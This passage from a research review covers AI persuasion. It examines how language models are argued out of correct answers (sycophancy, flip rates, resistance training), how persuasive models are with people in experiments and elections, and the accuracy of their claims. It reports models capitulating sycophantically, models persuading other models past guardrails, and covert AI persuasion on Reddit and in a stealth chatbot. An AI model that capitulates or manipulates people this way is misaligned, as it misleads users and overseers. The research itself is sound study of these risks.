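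The paper also doesn't report how often models capitulated, because the team ran each conversation five times and recorded a failure if the model capitulated in any run. The team didn't test people in the same conversations, so the comparison with human core beliefs remains theoretical. The procedure is also unclear, because the paper describes conversations as stopping at the first capitulation in one passage and continuing for all 20 turns in another. The results show that determined researchers could break every model, but an operator can't tell from them how likely an ordinary Moon-landing sceptic is to do so.

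### Wrong arguments without social pressure

A model can abandon a correct answer without any friendship or insistence. In *Who Flips?*, Nikeghbal, Kargaran and colleagues (2026) tested whether a wrong argument is enough by itself. They told a model to write an argument of one to ten sentences for a wrong answer to a multiple-choice question. In a fresh session, they asked the same model the question normally. If it answered correctly, they showed it the argument, introduced only as reasoning that supports another choice, and asked again. The flip rate is the share of correct answers that the model then abandoned.

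Across 2,052 questions in 57 subjects, the average flip rate ranged from 17.5% for Qwen3.5-35B to 97.3% for the older Llama-3.1-8B. GPT-5.1's rate was 23.4%. Larger models flipped less often within the Qwen family, but size predicted flip rates poorly across families. Llama-3.3-70B flipped almost twice as often as Qwen3.5-9B.

All seven models had a higher flip rate when they were told that they had written the argument themselves in an earlier session. The rate rose by 7.1 percentage points on average and by 18.7 for Qwen3.5-4B. The statement was true here, but a persuadee could make it falsely. They might not need to lie, since models contradict themselves between chats and a persuadee could quote an earlier answer.

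The researchers also gave each model arguments written by the others. Which model was challenged explained 76.7% of the variation in flip rates, while which model wrote the argument explained only 12.0%. For each question, the researchers picked the argument that flipped the most models. GPT-5.1 wrote the largest share of these (24.4%), and the selected arguments flipped it only 23.6% of the time. So the models that resist best may also be the best at arguing for something false. GPT-5.1 refused only 0.1% of requests to argue for a false answer. Llama-3.1-8B refused 41.3%, yet it gave in to nearly every wrong argument it saw. An operator therefore can't infer from a model's refusals that it will resist wrong arguments in a debate.

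Models abandoned 20.9% of their correct answers in elementary mathematics and 80.8% in "moral disputes". It is easier to make a plausible case for another answer in ethics or law than in arithmetic, and persuasion agents mostly argue about subjects like ethics and law. These figures come from a single challenge with the models' reasoning modes off. The experiment also did not test whether a good argument would correct a wrong answer, so a model that rarely changed its answers could have been judging arguments well or resisting all of them.

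### Persuasion tactics and training for resistance

In *Vulnerability of LLMs' Stated Beliefs?*, Huang, Kwak and An (2026) tried a wider range of tactics on six models, none of them at the frontier. The models answered 1,236 yes-or-no questions about general knowledge, medical research and whether a social media post was hateful. Over four turns, they received false messages that relied on repetition, logic, credibility or emotion. Some versions added a polite tone, statistics, or a source presented as a supervisor or "one of us". After each turn, the researchers checked the model's answer with a separate question, because a model may reject an argument in words and still change its answer.

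The smallest model, Llama 3.2-3B, kept its correct answers on only 3.5% of questions, averaged over the three domains, and 82.5% of its changes came after the first message. GPT-4o-mini did best, at 71.7%. The six models did worst on medical questions, averaging 18.0%. Tactics that work on people did not have consistent effects. Appeals to a supervisor's authority and to statistics each made Mistral 7B more resistant. GPT-4o-mini's resistance fell by 19 percentage points when its system prompt gave it low self-esteem, a change an operator could easily make.

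The team also asked models to rate their confidence along with each answer. Stating one's confidence tends to strengthen a belief in people, but it lowered the models' resistance on average in 12 of the 18 combinations of model and domain, and GPT-4o-mini lost 18.7 points overall. Perhaps the request brings out uncertainty that the answers alone would not show. The two weakest models in the main test, Llama 3.2-3B and Mistral 7B, mostly became more resistant, so the effect is not general, but it is a risk to check for.

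Finally, the researchers tried two remedies. They added a line to the system prompt telling the model to keep correct answers despite persuasive arguments. They also tried adversarial fine-tuning, here meaning further training on 400 conversations in which models had given in, with replies that identified the persuasive tactic and kept the right answer. The table shows the percentage of questions on which each model kept its correct answer despite the messages.

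| Model | No remedy | Instruction | Fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 60.1 | 95.0 | 98.6 |
| Qwen 2.5-7B | 39.2 | 41.8 | 41.4 |
| Mistral 7B | 35.7 | 72.1 | 79.3 |
| Qwen 2.5-72B | 33.1 | 59.5 | 63.1 |
| Llama 3.3-70B | 13.1 | 39.2 | 13.7 |
| Llama 3.2-3B | 9.1 | 24.5 | 11.5 |

The instruction takes almost no effort to add, yet it achieved most of what fine-tuning did and worked better than fine-tuning for both Llama models. Part of the difference between models may come from the fine-tuning method, since the team trained GPT-4o-mini through OpenAI's service and the others with a technique that adjusts only a small set of added parameters.

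Every persuasive message in the experiment was false, so a model that never changed its mind would score 100%. GPT-4o-mini's near-perfect result therefore can't show whether it learned to recognise bad arguments or to ignore all arguments.

The same weakness affects what models agree to write. In *LLM-Based Persuasion Enables Guardrail Override in Frontier LLMs*, Nogueira, Almeida and colleagues (2026) report that frontier models persuaded other models, and copies of themselves, to write false persuasive essays that those models refuse to write when asked directly.

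### Visible thinking and bad arguments

Writing out intermediate steps seems to help reasoning models resist wrong arguments, though it did not make them less biased in Kraishan's tests. In *Reasoning or Rambling?*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2025) had seven models try to persuade one another, and switched the thinking mode on and off in three of them. When the model being persuaded had answered a factual question correctly, turning on its thinking lowered the success rate of wrong arguments by 3.4 percentage points on average. The reduction was 10.4 points when the persuader also displayed its thinking.

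Thinking also helped the persuader, but only if the other model could see it. Including the thinking text with the argument raised the success rate by 21 percentage points on average. When the persuader thought first and then sent only its final argument, two of the three models became less persuasive.

To find out why visible thinking worked, the researchers replaced it with padding, random tokens or a repeated conclusion, each the same length as the original.

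| Text added to the argument | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 46.3% |
| The persuader's own thinking | 65.8% |
| Meaningless padding | 62.3% |
| Random tokens | 61.6% |
| The conclusion, repeated | 70.9% |
| Another model's thinking on the same question | 32.4% |

Adding padding to an argument was nearly as effective as adding real thinking, and repeating the conclusion was more effective than real thinking, so most of the benefit did not depend on the reasoning. Content still mattered in one case. Adding another model's thinking, which could conflict with the argument, made the argument less convincing than adding nothing.

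These persuadees were all language models, so the table doesn't show what convinces people. It suggests that a persuadee could move an agent as easily by pasting in a long, repetitive document as by reasoning with it, but how far this holds is uncertain. Nikeghbal and colleagues found no consistent advantage for ten-sentence arguments over one-sentence arguments, though ten sentences may be too few to show an effect of length. Zhao and colleagues also always made A the correct answer and D the target. Swapping the two preserved the overall pattern but changed the success rates.

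Cau and Pansanella (2025), in *Selective agreement, not sycophancy*, simulated multi-round debates among language models. The models often produced fallacies, which measurably changed other models' opinions. Fallacies of relevance (where the reason has no bearing on the conclusion) and of credibility (where the argument relies on who is speaking) were especially persuasive. The models drifted towards whichever opinion was more agreeable given how the discussion was framed, rather than agreeing with everyone, so the wording of the topic could favour one side before any argument began.

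### What a flip rate hides

An agent should sometimes change its mind. Bayes' rule gives the ideal size of the change. If $W$ means that the agent is wrong and $e$ is what the persuadee has just said, then

$$\frac{P(W \mid e)}{P(\neg W \mid e)} = \frac{P(W)}{P(\neg W)} \times \frac{P(e \mid W)}{P(e \mid \neg W)}$$

The last fraction measures how much more likely the remark is if the agent is wrong than if it is right. Suppose an agent starts with a 1% chance of being wrong, and a committed believer says "I don't agree". Believers say this whether the agent is right or wrong, so the fraction is close to one and the agent should hardly change its estimate. Now suppose the persuadee produces a genuine document that is 20 times more likely to exist if the agent is wrong than if it is right. The odds go from 1:99 to 20:99, and the chance of being wrong rises to about 17%.

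*Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) defines factual sycophancy as moving towards the user's view by more than its value as evidence justifies. In practice, nobody knows exactly how much movement is justified, so researchers need cruder tests. *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (Ma, Zou and colleagues, 2026) separately counts the correct answers a model drops when a user merely states a wrong one and the wrong answers it corrects when given real evidence. A single flip rate can't distinguish a model that does well on both measures from one that does badly on both. For the same reason, training has to balance resisting arguments with accepting them.

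Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, took flip rates apart using eleven commercial models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra. They replayed a question and the model's own answer, added one line of pushback from the user, and asked for the answer again. They then repeated the replay with that line deleted. For a given line $\ell$, the effect is

$$\Delta_\ell = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(r_{i\ell} - r_{i0}\right)$$

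where $r_{i\ell}$ is the share of replays of item $i$ in which the answer changed after the pushback, and $r_{i0}$ is the share that changed without it. The subtraction matters because models sometimes change an answer for no reason. On the longer arithmetic problems, Claude Haiku 4.5 did so about 26% of the time.

Models differed in which kind of pushback moved them more. On 240 short moral dilemmas, some pushback messages asserted the opposite verdict and others only disputed the model's answer. A fairly confident opinion moved GPT-5-mini by 38.1 percentage points, while a mild objection moved it by 4.7. Claude Haiku 4.5 moved less for the opinion (13.1 points) than for the objection (21.7). Across ten models, the rankings under the two kinds of pushback were almost uncorrelated (−0.01), so no single ranking from most to least sycophantic fits both.

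Both kinds of line moved models nearly 40 points more on dilemmas where their own answers were divided than on dilemmas where they always gave the same answer. The opinion moved Claude Sonnet 5 by 25.5 points overall, but by 91.7 points on the ten dilemmas where its own answers were most evenly split. An average over many easy questions would badly understate the risk for an agent that argues about only one hard question. Claude Opus 5 did not move on either kind of dilemma, which is encouraging, but a single sentence is a much weaker test than 20 turns of philosophical pressure.

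Because arithmetic problems have right answers, Huang and Zhang could separate corrections from capitulations. Both models would have a high flip rate, but only Claude Sonnet 4.6's flips were mostly improvements. Under the confident opinion, it gave up wrong answers far more readily than correct ones, a difference of 51.1 points. The share of its replies that showed numerical work rose from 15% without pushback to between 70% and 91% under most of the polite lines, and in those cases it usually ended with the correct answer. Claude Haiku 4.5 gave up correct answers more readily than wrong ones under the confident opinion, by 16.5 points. Of its replies to that opinion that showed no working, 98% switched answers.

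Small models seem to respond more to the answer a user supplies than to disagreement itself. *Not One Belief* (Tran, 2026) tested 81 factual errors that Qwen2.5-7B had repeated when asked again. Repeating the question further fixed two of them, and asking in a new chat fixed none. Stating the correct answer fixed 75% to 95%, depending on the wording, but stating a plausible wrong answer also overturned many answers that had been right. *Talked Out of the Truth* (2026) found something similar in five models that process images as well as text. On average, the models agreed with a bare statement of the wrong answer 57.9% of the time, compared with 45.1% for an appeal to authority and 39.8% for an appeal to what other people think. Neither result fits a model that weighs evidence according to Bayes' rule.

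### Does an induced belief affect later work?

Many agents do other jobs after a conversation ends, so a belief that a persuadee plants could in principle affect that later work. Jeong, Houmansadr and colleagues (2026) argued with agents about controversial topics such as online privacy, then gave them an unrelated coding or web research task. Most of the experiments used GPT-4.1-nano, a small model. When the team appealed to authority, 69% of this model's stances changed and stayed changed after eight unrelated questions, compared with 52% when the team used no particular tactic.

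After a persuasive conversation, agents spent 56% longer on web research and visited 16.3% more websites than after a neutral one. On coding tasks, they finished in about half the time and made larger revisions. At first sight, persuasion seems to have affected unrelated work.

The comparison with agents that had no prior conversation points to another explanation. Those agents spent 83 seconds on web research, compared with 61 for agents that had the neutral conversation and 96 for those that had the persuasive one, and they visited slightly more websites than the persuaded agents. So on several measures, the neutral conversation changed behaviour more than the persuasive one did. Agents that resisted the argument also behaved much like those that accepted it, and the most easily persuaded agents showed no reliably larger changes. None of these results is what we would expect if the new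 belief had caused the changes in behaviour.

A second experiment gives the idea more support. The researchers skipped the persuasion and wrote a belief or disbelief into the agent's context before the task. Agents given the belief ran an average of 3.2 searches, while those given the disbelief ran 4.4, a difference unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.002). It is unclear why a view on an unrelated topic would reduce searching. Operators who reuse one long-running agent for many people have some reason to clear its context between conversations, but the evidence that persuasion itself affects other tasks is weak.

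### When the agent has a side to argue

Most of these experiments tested a model that was only answering questions, whereas a persuasion agent has a goal. In *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* (2026), an experiment with human participants, the system prompt told the model to argue only for its assigned position, "without declining, hedging, or providing neutral overviews". An agent with that instruction is probably much harder to convert than the flip rates suggest. GPT-4o-mini's resistance rose from 60.1% to 95.0% after a single instruction, which supports this, although the Llama results show that some agents would still give in most of the time.

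An instruction never to hedge works equally well for a false position, and it stops the agent from admitting a mistake. If a debunking agent gets the date of a document wrong and the persuadee produces the original, the agent should concede the date and explain why its main claim still holds, but the instruction pushes it to defend the error. The persuadee also learns nothing from the agent's disagreement if it would disagree whatever they said. An operator could instead tell the agent to hold its main claim, concede specific errors, and report any evidence strong enough to overturn the claim. None of these studies tested an instruction like that.

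## How far can AI change what people believe?

In experiments that pay participants, one text conversation with a language model typically moves people's views by about 4 to 14 points on a 100-point scale, and recent models are more persuasive than expert human persuaders. Most of the change fades within months. The effect looks far smaller outside such experiments, probably because few people will sit through an argument unless they are paid to.

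### Talking people out of conspiracy theories

In the first large trial of AI debunking, *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (2024), Costello, Pennycook and Rand had 2,190 believers discuss a conspiracy theory with GPT-4 Turbo, which tailored its evidence to each person. Belief fell by about 20% on average, and the effect was still there two months later. Many psychologists had thought that evidence can't shift these beliefs because they meet a psychological need. Costello, Pennycook and Rand suspected that earlier corrections had failed because they were too weak and too generic.

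The 20% reduction is relative to the starting belief, so someone who began at 80 on a 100-point scale would end at about 64, still leaning towards the theory.

*Science*, which published the trial, later attached an expression of concern, a notice that warns readers about a paper without retracting it. According to Phelan's *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article*, the researchers learned that problems with their public dataset made some of the reported values hard to reproduce. They then found that the manuscript and the published analysis had applied the screening criteria inconsistently. Retraction Watch's *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories* reports that the researchers say their findings still hold after a reanalysis. Screening determines which participants' answers are included, so the exact size of the effect is less certain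 than it first appeared.

Later experiments have also found that AI debunking works. Uko (2026), in *Purpose-built chatbot debunks conspiracy theories*, describes a follow-up by researchers at Cornell, MIT and Carnegie Mellon in which a chatbot reduced belief in emerging conspiracy theories. *Just the Facts* (2026) tested what makes the conversations work by changing the model's instructions. When the model had to persuade without evidence or reasoned counterargument, belief fell by only 3.8 points. When the researchers warned participants that the AI would try to persuade them, belief still fell by 9.1 points, not detectably less than in the standard version. A debunking agent therefore seems to lose little of its effect by declaring its goal, which is encouraging for those who want persuasion agents to do so.

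Besides debunking conspiracy theories, models can argue people into them, as Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) found in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*.

### AI against expert persuaders

A 10-point shift is hard to judge without knowing what a skilled person could do in the same conversation. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared AI with expert humans in four experiments, with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 people to be persuaded. Several of the researchers work at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models. They released the study in June 2026 and revised it in November.

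In the first three experiments, each persuadee rated their agreement with one of ten stances on UK policy, chatted by text with a person or a model for a median of 14 minutes, and rated the stance again. Nobody told them which kind of partner they had. The researchers measured every effect against a control group that chatted with ChatGPT about a non-political topic, so an effect of 8 means ratings moved 8 points more than in that group. The models included Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and the researchers used system prompts to instruct them to persuade by providing information.

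The human side included skilled persuaders with strong incentives. The "selected laypeople" were the best performers among 1,154 online workers in a four-round persuasion tournament. The 56 elite debaters had all reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. The debaters chose the issues they expected to argue best and got about eight hours of paid research time. The top prize was £1,000 for every group except the random laypeople.

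| Human persuaders | Number | Their effect (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random laypeople | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Selected laypeople | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The first four leads are measured from the models' average over three experiments, while the last is measured only from the models in the same experiment as the coached debaters. If we compare debaters only with the models in their own experiment, the models led by 6.0 points before coaching and 4.1 after.

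Even the best human persuader in the first two experiments, a coached debater, had a smaller estimated effect than the models' average (9.9 points versus 13.9). The models were also better at getting people to switch sides. Among people who initially opposed the stance, 48% of those who talked to a model ended up supporting it, compared with 24% to 34% across the groups of human persuaders.

During coaching, the debaters could practise against the AI that had beaten them, read its prompt, see how far each of their past conversations had moved the persuadee, and look up what the AI would have written at any point. Afterwards they wrote longer messages with more facts, but their persuasive effect rose by only 1.0 point, which could easily be due to chance.

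Some features of the platform favoured the models. It blocked copying and pasting, and human persuaders couldn't type while they waited for a reply. These restrictions kept AI-written text out of their messages, but also stopped them from using the prepared answers a real campaign would have. The persuaders were also strangers to the people they were talking to. A friend or a family doctor might do better against a model than a debating champion does.

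### Why quantity seems to matter

A typical model reply ran to 294 words and arrived in under a second, while the human debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. Hackenburg and colleagues therefore added a condition in which the models had to write at human length and speed.

Delaying the replies was easy, but models follow word limits only loosely. The researchers solved this by setting a new target each day:

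$$\ell_t = \frac{E - p_t M_t}{1 - p_t}$$

Here $E$ is the intended average length, $M_t$ is the model's average so far, and $p_t$ is the share of the planned sample already collected. Suppose the goal is 50 words and the model has averaged 60 by the halfway point. The new target is $(50 - 0.5 \times 60)/0.5 = 40$ words, which brings the final average back to 50 if the model complies. In practice, the constrained models averaged 55 words and 92 seconds per reply, close to the coached debaters' 59 words and 110 seconds.

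Under these limits, the models' 4.1-point lead over the coached debaters fell to zero, with a 95% confidence interval from −1.7 to 1.6. This suggests that the lead depended on message length, since some of it should have survived in shorter messages if the models had won by choosing better arguments or being more likeable. Persuadees' ratings fit this explanation. Their ratings of argument strength and of how much they had learned each fell by about 12 points under the limits, while their ratings of enjoyment and of feeling understood fell only about half as much.

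The researchers think persuasion depends mainly on the number of factual claims. Unconstrained models made about 37 checkable claims per conversation and constrained models about 12. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the number of claims, accurate or not, explained 89% of the variation in persuasive effect. Once the researchers accounted for the number of claims, the remaining difference between people and models was not statistically significant.

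However, the researchers' own data suggest that the number of claims isn't enough to explain persuasion. Coached debaters made about 1.6 more claims per conversation, a 54% increase, which implies a total of roughly 4.6. The constrained models made more than twice as many but were no more persuasive. Perhaps each of the debaters' claims was more persuasive. The limits also changed length and speed together, so we can't tell from the experiment which mattered more.

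*Just the Facts* offers another reason for caution. Telling the debunking model to be as brief as it could while still being persuasive cut its output from 1,226 words per conversation to 588, and its claims from 26 to 18. Belief still fell by 13.8 points, and the results were about four times more likely if brevity made no difference than if it did. This may be compatible with the contest with debaters, where the limits cut the models' output much further, from about 1,900 words per conversation to about 350, judging by average message length and number of turns. Even then, the models kept roughly 70% of their effect. So the first few hundred words probably produce most of the effect, and the rest gives a model its edge over people.

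It is also unclear why making more claims is more persuasive. Hackenburg and colleagues list three possibilities: each claim may add a little, a longer list may be more likely to contain the argument that a particular person finds convincing, or people may treat the length of the list as a sign that the case is strong. The first two are compatible with rational persuasion. In the third, people rely on a shortcut (the "peripheral route" in the elaboration likelihood model), which a language model could exploit by making many poor arguments. An operator can't tell from the size of the effect which of these is happening.

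### Voters and elections

Voters' opinions of presidential candidates are probably harder to move than the policy stances in that contest, which were mostly matters on which people could learn something new. AIhub's *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters in either direction* (2026) describes trials, published in *Nature* in 2025, in which David Rand, Gordon Pennycook and colleagues randomly assigned voters to a chatbot that promoted one candidate or the other. The first trial, on the 2024 presidential election, involved more than 2,000 Americans. About six minutes with a pro-Harris chatbot moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards Kamala Harris on a 100-point scale, according to *AI chatbots are reshaping political persuasion*, a summary from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank.

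This 3.9-point shift is about four times the average effect of the political advertisements that researchers tested in 2016 and 2020. It measures a change in preference, not in vote share, so a Trump supporter who moves from 10 to 14 on a scale of preference for Harris will still vote for Trump. The effects were larger in Canada's and Poland's 2025 elections, perhaps because Americans had already heard so much about both candidates.

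*Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) tested seven models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI in two survey experiments with 19,145 responses. The models were more persuasive than standard campaign advertisements. Claude models were the most persuasive and Grok was the least.

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), an earlier study from Hackenburg's group, compared 19 models on several hundred issues, with more than 42,000 UK participants. Simon (2026) summarises the main results in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*. Conversations moved people by around 10 points on average and were 41% to 52% more effective than a single written message, depending on the model. Training a model to persuade mattered more than its size. Telling it to include many facts also helped, while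 tailoring the message to a person's demographics and attitudes did little. Operators therefore don't need much personal data on voters to run an effective persuasion agent.

### From opinions to actions

A campaign usually wants people to do something, such as vote, donate or sign. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, tested whether a model could get people to sign real petitions on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare. Across two experiments with 14,779 UK adults, the model spent about seven minutes trying to persuade each person in the treatment group to sign one of eight petitions. The researchers counted only people who then went to a separate website and signed with their name and email address. Compared with a chat on a neutral topic, the conversations raised the share who signed by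 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second.

The researchers found no sign that the most convincing conversations also produced the most petition signatures. They compared 15 combinations of model and conversation type in the first experiment and eight persuasion strategies in the second. The correlation between a condition's effect on support for the petition and its effect on signing was 0.05 in the first experiment and 0.18 in the second.

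These correlations are weaker evidence than they look because each rests on very few data points. With 15 conditions, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.5 to 0.5, and with eight, from about −0.6 to 0.8. The eight strategies also had fairly similar effects on signing, which makes any correlation hard to detect.

Of the strategies tested, giving facts about the issue was among the best for changing opinions but the worst for getting signatures, raising signing by 16.2 points. Helping people plan exactly how they would act raised signing by 21.2 points, and a prompt that let the model combine all the strategies raised it by 23.7. How much people said they had learned correlated closely with the change in their opinions but not with their willingness to sign.

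One plausible explanation is that the conversations affected two different groups. Opinions changed mostly among people who did not already support the petition, while signing increased mostly among those who did. Political scientists call the first effect persuasion and the second mobilisation. Mobilising supporters who haven't yet signed doesn't require giving them more facts.

A model also raised more money than professional fundraisers. In the last of their four experiments comparing models with human experts, Hackenburg and colleagues recruited 18 canvassers from AppcoUK, a fundraising firm that had raised £824,297 for Save the Children between 2016 and 2023. After talking to a canvasser or to Claude Opus 4.6, each participant could give the charity any part of a £1 bonus. Compared with a neutral chat, the canvassers increased the average donation by 6.6p and the model by 21.3p.

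The researchers prompted the model to explain concretely what a donation achieves. They did not repeat the human speed and length limits here, so we can't tell whether quantity also explains this result, though the petition results give some reason to doubt it. Giving away £1 of unexpected money is easy, as is signing a petition, so neither study shows that a model could persuade people to make large or regular donations.

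### How quickly the effects fade

Operators and regulators should care most about how much of the persuasive effect remains when it matters, for example on polling day. In the *Levers* study, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month. In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues contacted their participants again, and 2,782 people from the first three experiments gave their views 5 to 10 months after the conversation.

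Among these people, the models' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero. The models still had an advantage over the human persuaders, but it had shrunk to 1.5 points. When the participants in the fundraising experiment got a new £1 bonus about four and a half months later, the earlier conversation had no detectable effect on how much they gave.

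If participants had only been trying to please the researchers, the effect should have vanished once the study was over, but 1.9 points remained. A campaign trying to swing an election would still need to hold its conversations shortly before the vote or repeat them. Nobody in these experiments had the same argument with a model every week, so we don't know whether repetition would build up the effect or bore people.

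### Eight weeks of hidden argument

In all the studies so far, participants were paid to interact with a persuader. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Kalla, 2026) tested something closer to everyday use, with 3,160 participants in three groups. The first group had a chatbot that secretly argued against their existing view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up naturally. The second had an ordinary chatbot, and the third had an ordinary chatbot followed by one openly persuasive conversation.

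The eight weeks of stealth persuasion moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, a very small shift compared with how widely people's views are spread. The single open conversation moved them by 0.36, about ten times as much. On a question with two possible answers, the shifts were equivalent to 1 and 21 percentage points.

The result counts against the common fear that a chatbot maker could quietly turn its users towards a political cause. Kalla also worked on the benchmark in which models beat campaign advertisements, so the small effect can't be explained by a sceptic's choice of methods. Kalla concludes that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracies, because a chatbot can't force its users into an overtly persuasive conversation.

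However, the hidden agent and the open conversation differed in several ways. The hidden agent could argue only when the policy came up, which for most people is presumably not often. It also had to stay inconspicuous, so it couldn't deliver dozens of facts in a row. The open conversation came at the end, so its effect had less time to fade. The safeguards needed depend on how often the topic came up. If it rarely did, the hidden agent had few chances to persuade, and an operator could create more by steering conversations towards politics. If it came up often and people still didn't change their views, hidden persuasion is weak in itself.

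### The midterms and the problem of getting a reply

Campaigns openly used AI to try to persuade voters on a large scale in the 2026 US midterm elections, and foreign or covert influence operations reportedly use AI to hold conversations too. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* (2026) describes a growing number of candidates who used language models to text voters. The agents worked from campaign-approved material and could hold thousands of conversations a day. They recorded what voters cared about, and some tried to change voters' minds. Ace Parsi, a Democrat in a heavily Republican part of West Virginia, was "personally pretty against AI" but used it because he wanted voters to feel listened to.

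People in the texting business disagreed about whether AI bots would work for political texting, according to NPR's *Getting campaign text messages ahead of midterms?* (2026). Some expected a revolution because the bots can answer questions and gather data, while others thought political texts were a limited and annoying tool that AI would not improve.

Much depends on how many people write back. Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, separate two steps that laboratory studies tend to merge: a voter must first receive a message and then accept it. If $r$ is the share of contacted people who have the conversation and $\Delta$ is its average effect on them, the average effect on everyone contacted is

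$$\bar{\Delta} = r\,\Delta$$

In a paid experiment, $r$ is close to one by design. 虎嗅网's *AI的说服靠的不是懂你，是把你淹没* (2026), a Chinese-language summary of a news feature in *Science*, reports that only 73 of 8,000 people were willing to discuss politics with an AI, which gives a rough estimate of 0.9% for $r$ elsewhere. The figure is secondhand and not from the midterms, so a texting campaign could do better or worse.

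Suppose a campaign texts a million people and 0.9% of them, about 9,000, have a full conversation. If each conversation were as effective as Kalla's open conversation, which moved 21 people in 100 on a policy question, about 1,900 people would change their answer. If the effect then faded as it did in the long follow-up, fewer than 300 of them would still hold the new view several months later. Candidate preferences would probably move less than opinions on a policy. A thousand votes can still decide a close race, but the shift across everyone texted would be far smaller than the double-digit shifts in the experiments.

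The cost of reaching people also removes much of AI's price advantage. A model can write a reply for almost nothing, but Simon reports Chen and colleagues' estimate that persuading one voter with a chatbot costs $48 to $75, including the cost of finding willing listeners. Traditional methods cost about $100, so a chatbot saves a campaign about a quarter to a half.

### Do the experiments overstate real influence?

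Simon argues that being persuasive is easy compared with getting someone's attention. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, goes further. If every campaign and intelligence agency has access to a persuader better than any human, we should be able to see the results, but Tadepalli finds no evidence of them outside studies. Tadepalli's explanation is that AIs can out-debate people but can't make them listen.

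The argument about attention is strong, and the researchers who ran the experiments largely accept it. Hackenburg and colleagues warn in the petition study that paying participants holds their attention in a way that may be hard to reproduce elsewhere. The argument from missing results is weaker, because a shift of 1,900 people in a million would be invisible in an election result, which has many other causes. The lack of visible effects is evidence against very large effects, but it is only weak evidence against effects that could decide a close election.

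Some people seek out arguments against their views without being paid to listen. On the Reddit forum r/ChangeMyView, users post an opinion, invite others to argue with it, and award a "delta" to a comment that changes their view. The Decoder reported that researchers at the University of Zurich ran AI accounts there for about four months, secretly and without permission. The accounts posted 1,783 comments and earned 137 deltas, or one for every 13 comments. That rate probably overstates the effect on the general public, because the forum is for people who enjoy having their minds changed and a delta records an immediate reaction.

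Hundreds of millions of people talk to chatbots every week, some of them about politics. Kalla's experiment shows that this alone is not enough to change beliefs, because participants used their chatbot freely for eight weeks and hardly moved. But someone who asks a chatbot directly whether a conspiracy theory is true or how to vote is already giving it the attention that campaigns struggle to buy, and has invited the kind of open, fact-filled answer that moved people most in the experiments. Neither Kalla's hidden arguments nor unsolicited campaign texts test this case.

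Self-selection should also affect what a campaign's agent achieves, because the people most likely to answer a candidate's text are probably those who already like the candidate. Their opinion has little room to improve, and an agent that tries to convert opponents will reach few of them. But in the petition study, existing supporters were the group that a short conversation moved to act. If the same is true of voting, AI canvassing could affect turnout more than opinion, and surveys of people's views would not detect the effect on turnout.

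## Does AI persuasion favour true beliefs?

AI persuasion does not favour true beliefs on average. A language model arguing for a false belief is about as persuasive as one arguing against it, unless its developer or operator has stopped it from arguing for false beliefs. True beliefs have an advantage only in narrower circumstances, such as when people already know enough about a question to notice a bad answer.

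### More claims, and less accurate ones

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* provides the largest body of evidence on accuracy. Its three experiments involved 76,977 people in the UK and 707 political issues. The researchers extracted 466,769 checkable claims from the conversations and used a model with web search to rate each claim's accuracy from 0 to 100. On a sample of messages, its ratings correlated at 0.84 with those of professional fact-checkers. Overall, 81% of the claims scored above 50, the researchers' threshold for accuracy.

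Prompting a model to use facts and evidence made it more persuasive. It moved people 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for a prompt that just said to be as persuasive as possible, a gain of 27%. Further training could add as much as 51%. The most effective kind used a reward model, a second model trained on 56,283 conversations to predict how far a reply would move someone. The persuasion agent wrote at least 12 candidate replies at each turn and sent the one with the highest prediction. This method raised the small open-weight Llama-3.1-8B from about 6 points to about 9, level with the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. The researchers' trend line predicts that training a model with ten times as much computing power would add only 1.6 points.

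Methods that raised persuasion also tended to raise the number of claims. Across the eight persuasion strategies, each additional claim per conversation was associated with 0.3 points more persuasion. The correlation was 0.76, but the data are compatible with values from 0.05 to 0.99.

The same methods lowered accuracy. When the March 2025 version of GPT-4o was prompted to use facts, the share of its claims that were accurate fell from 78% to 62%. It also made more than 25 claims per conversation instead of fewer than ten, so a person would have read roughly nine or ten inaccurate claims instead of about two. The reward model reduced accuracy by less, 2.2 percentage points. In the 500 or so conversations that the researchers expected to be most persuasive, the persuasive effect was 15.9 points and 30% of claims were inaccurate, compared with 16% on average. More than a third of GPT-4o's effect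 lasted a month, so people kept some opinions that rested partly on inaccurate claims.

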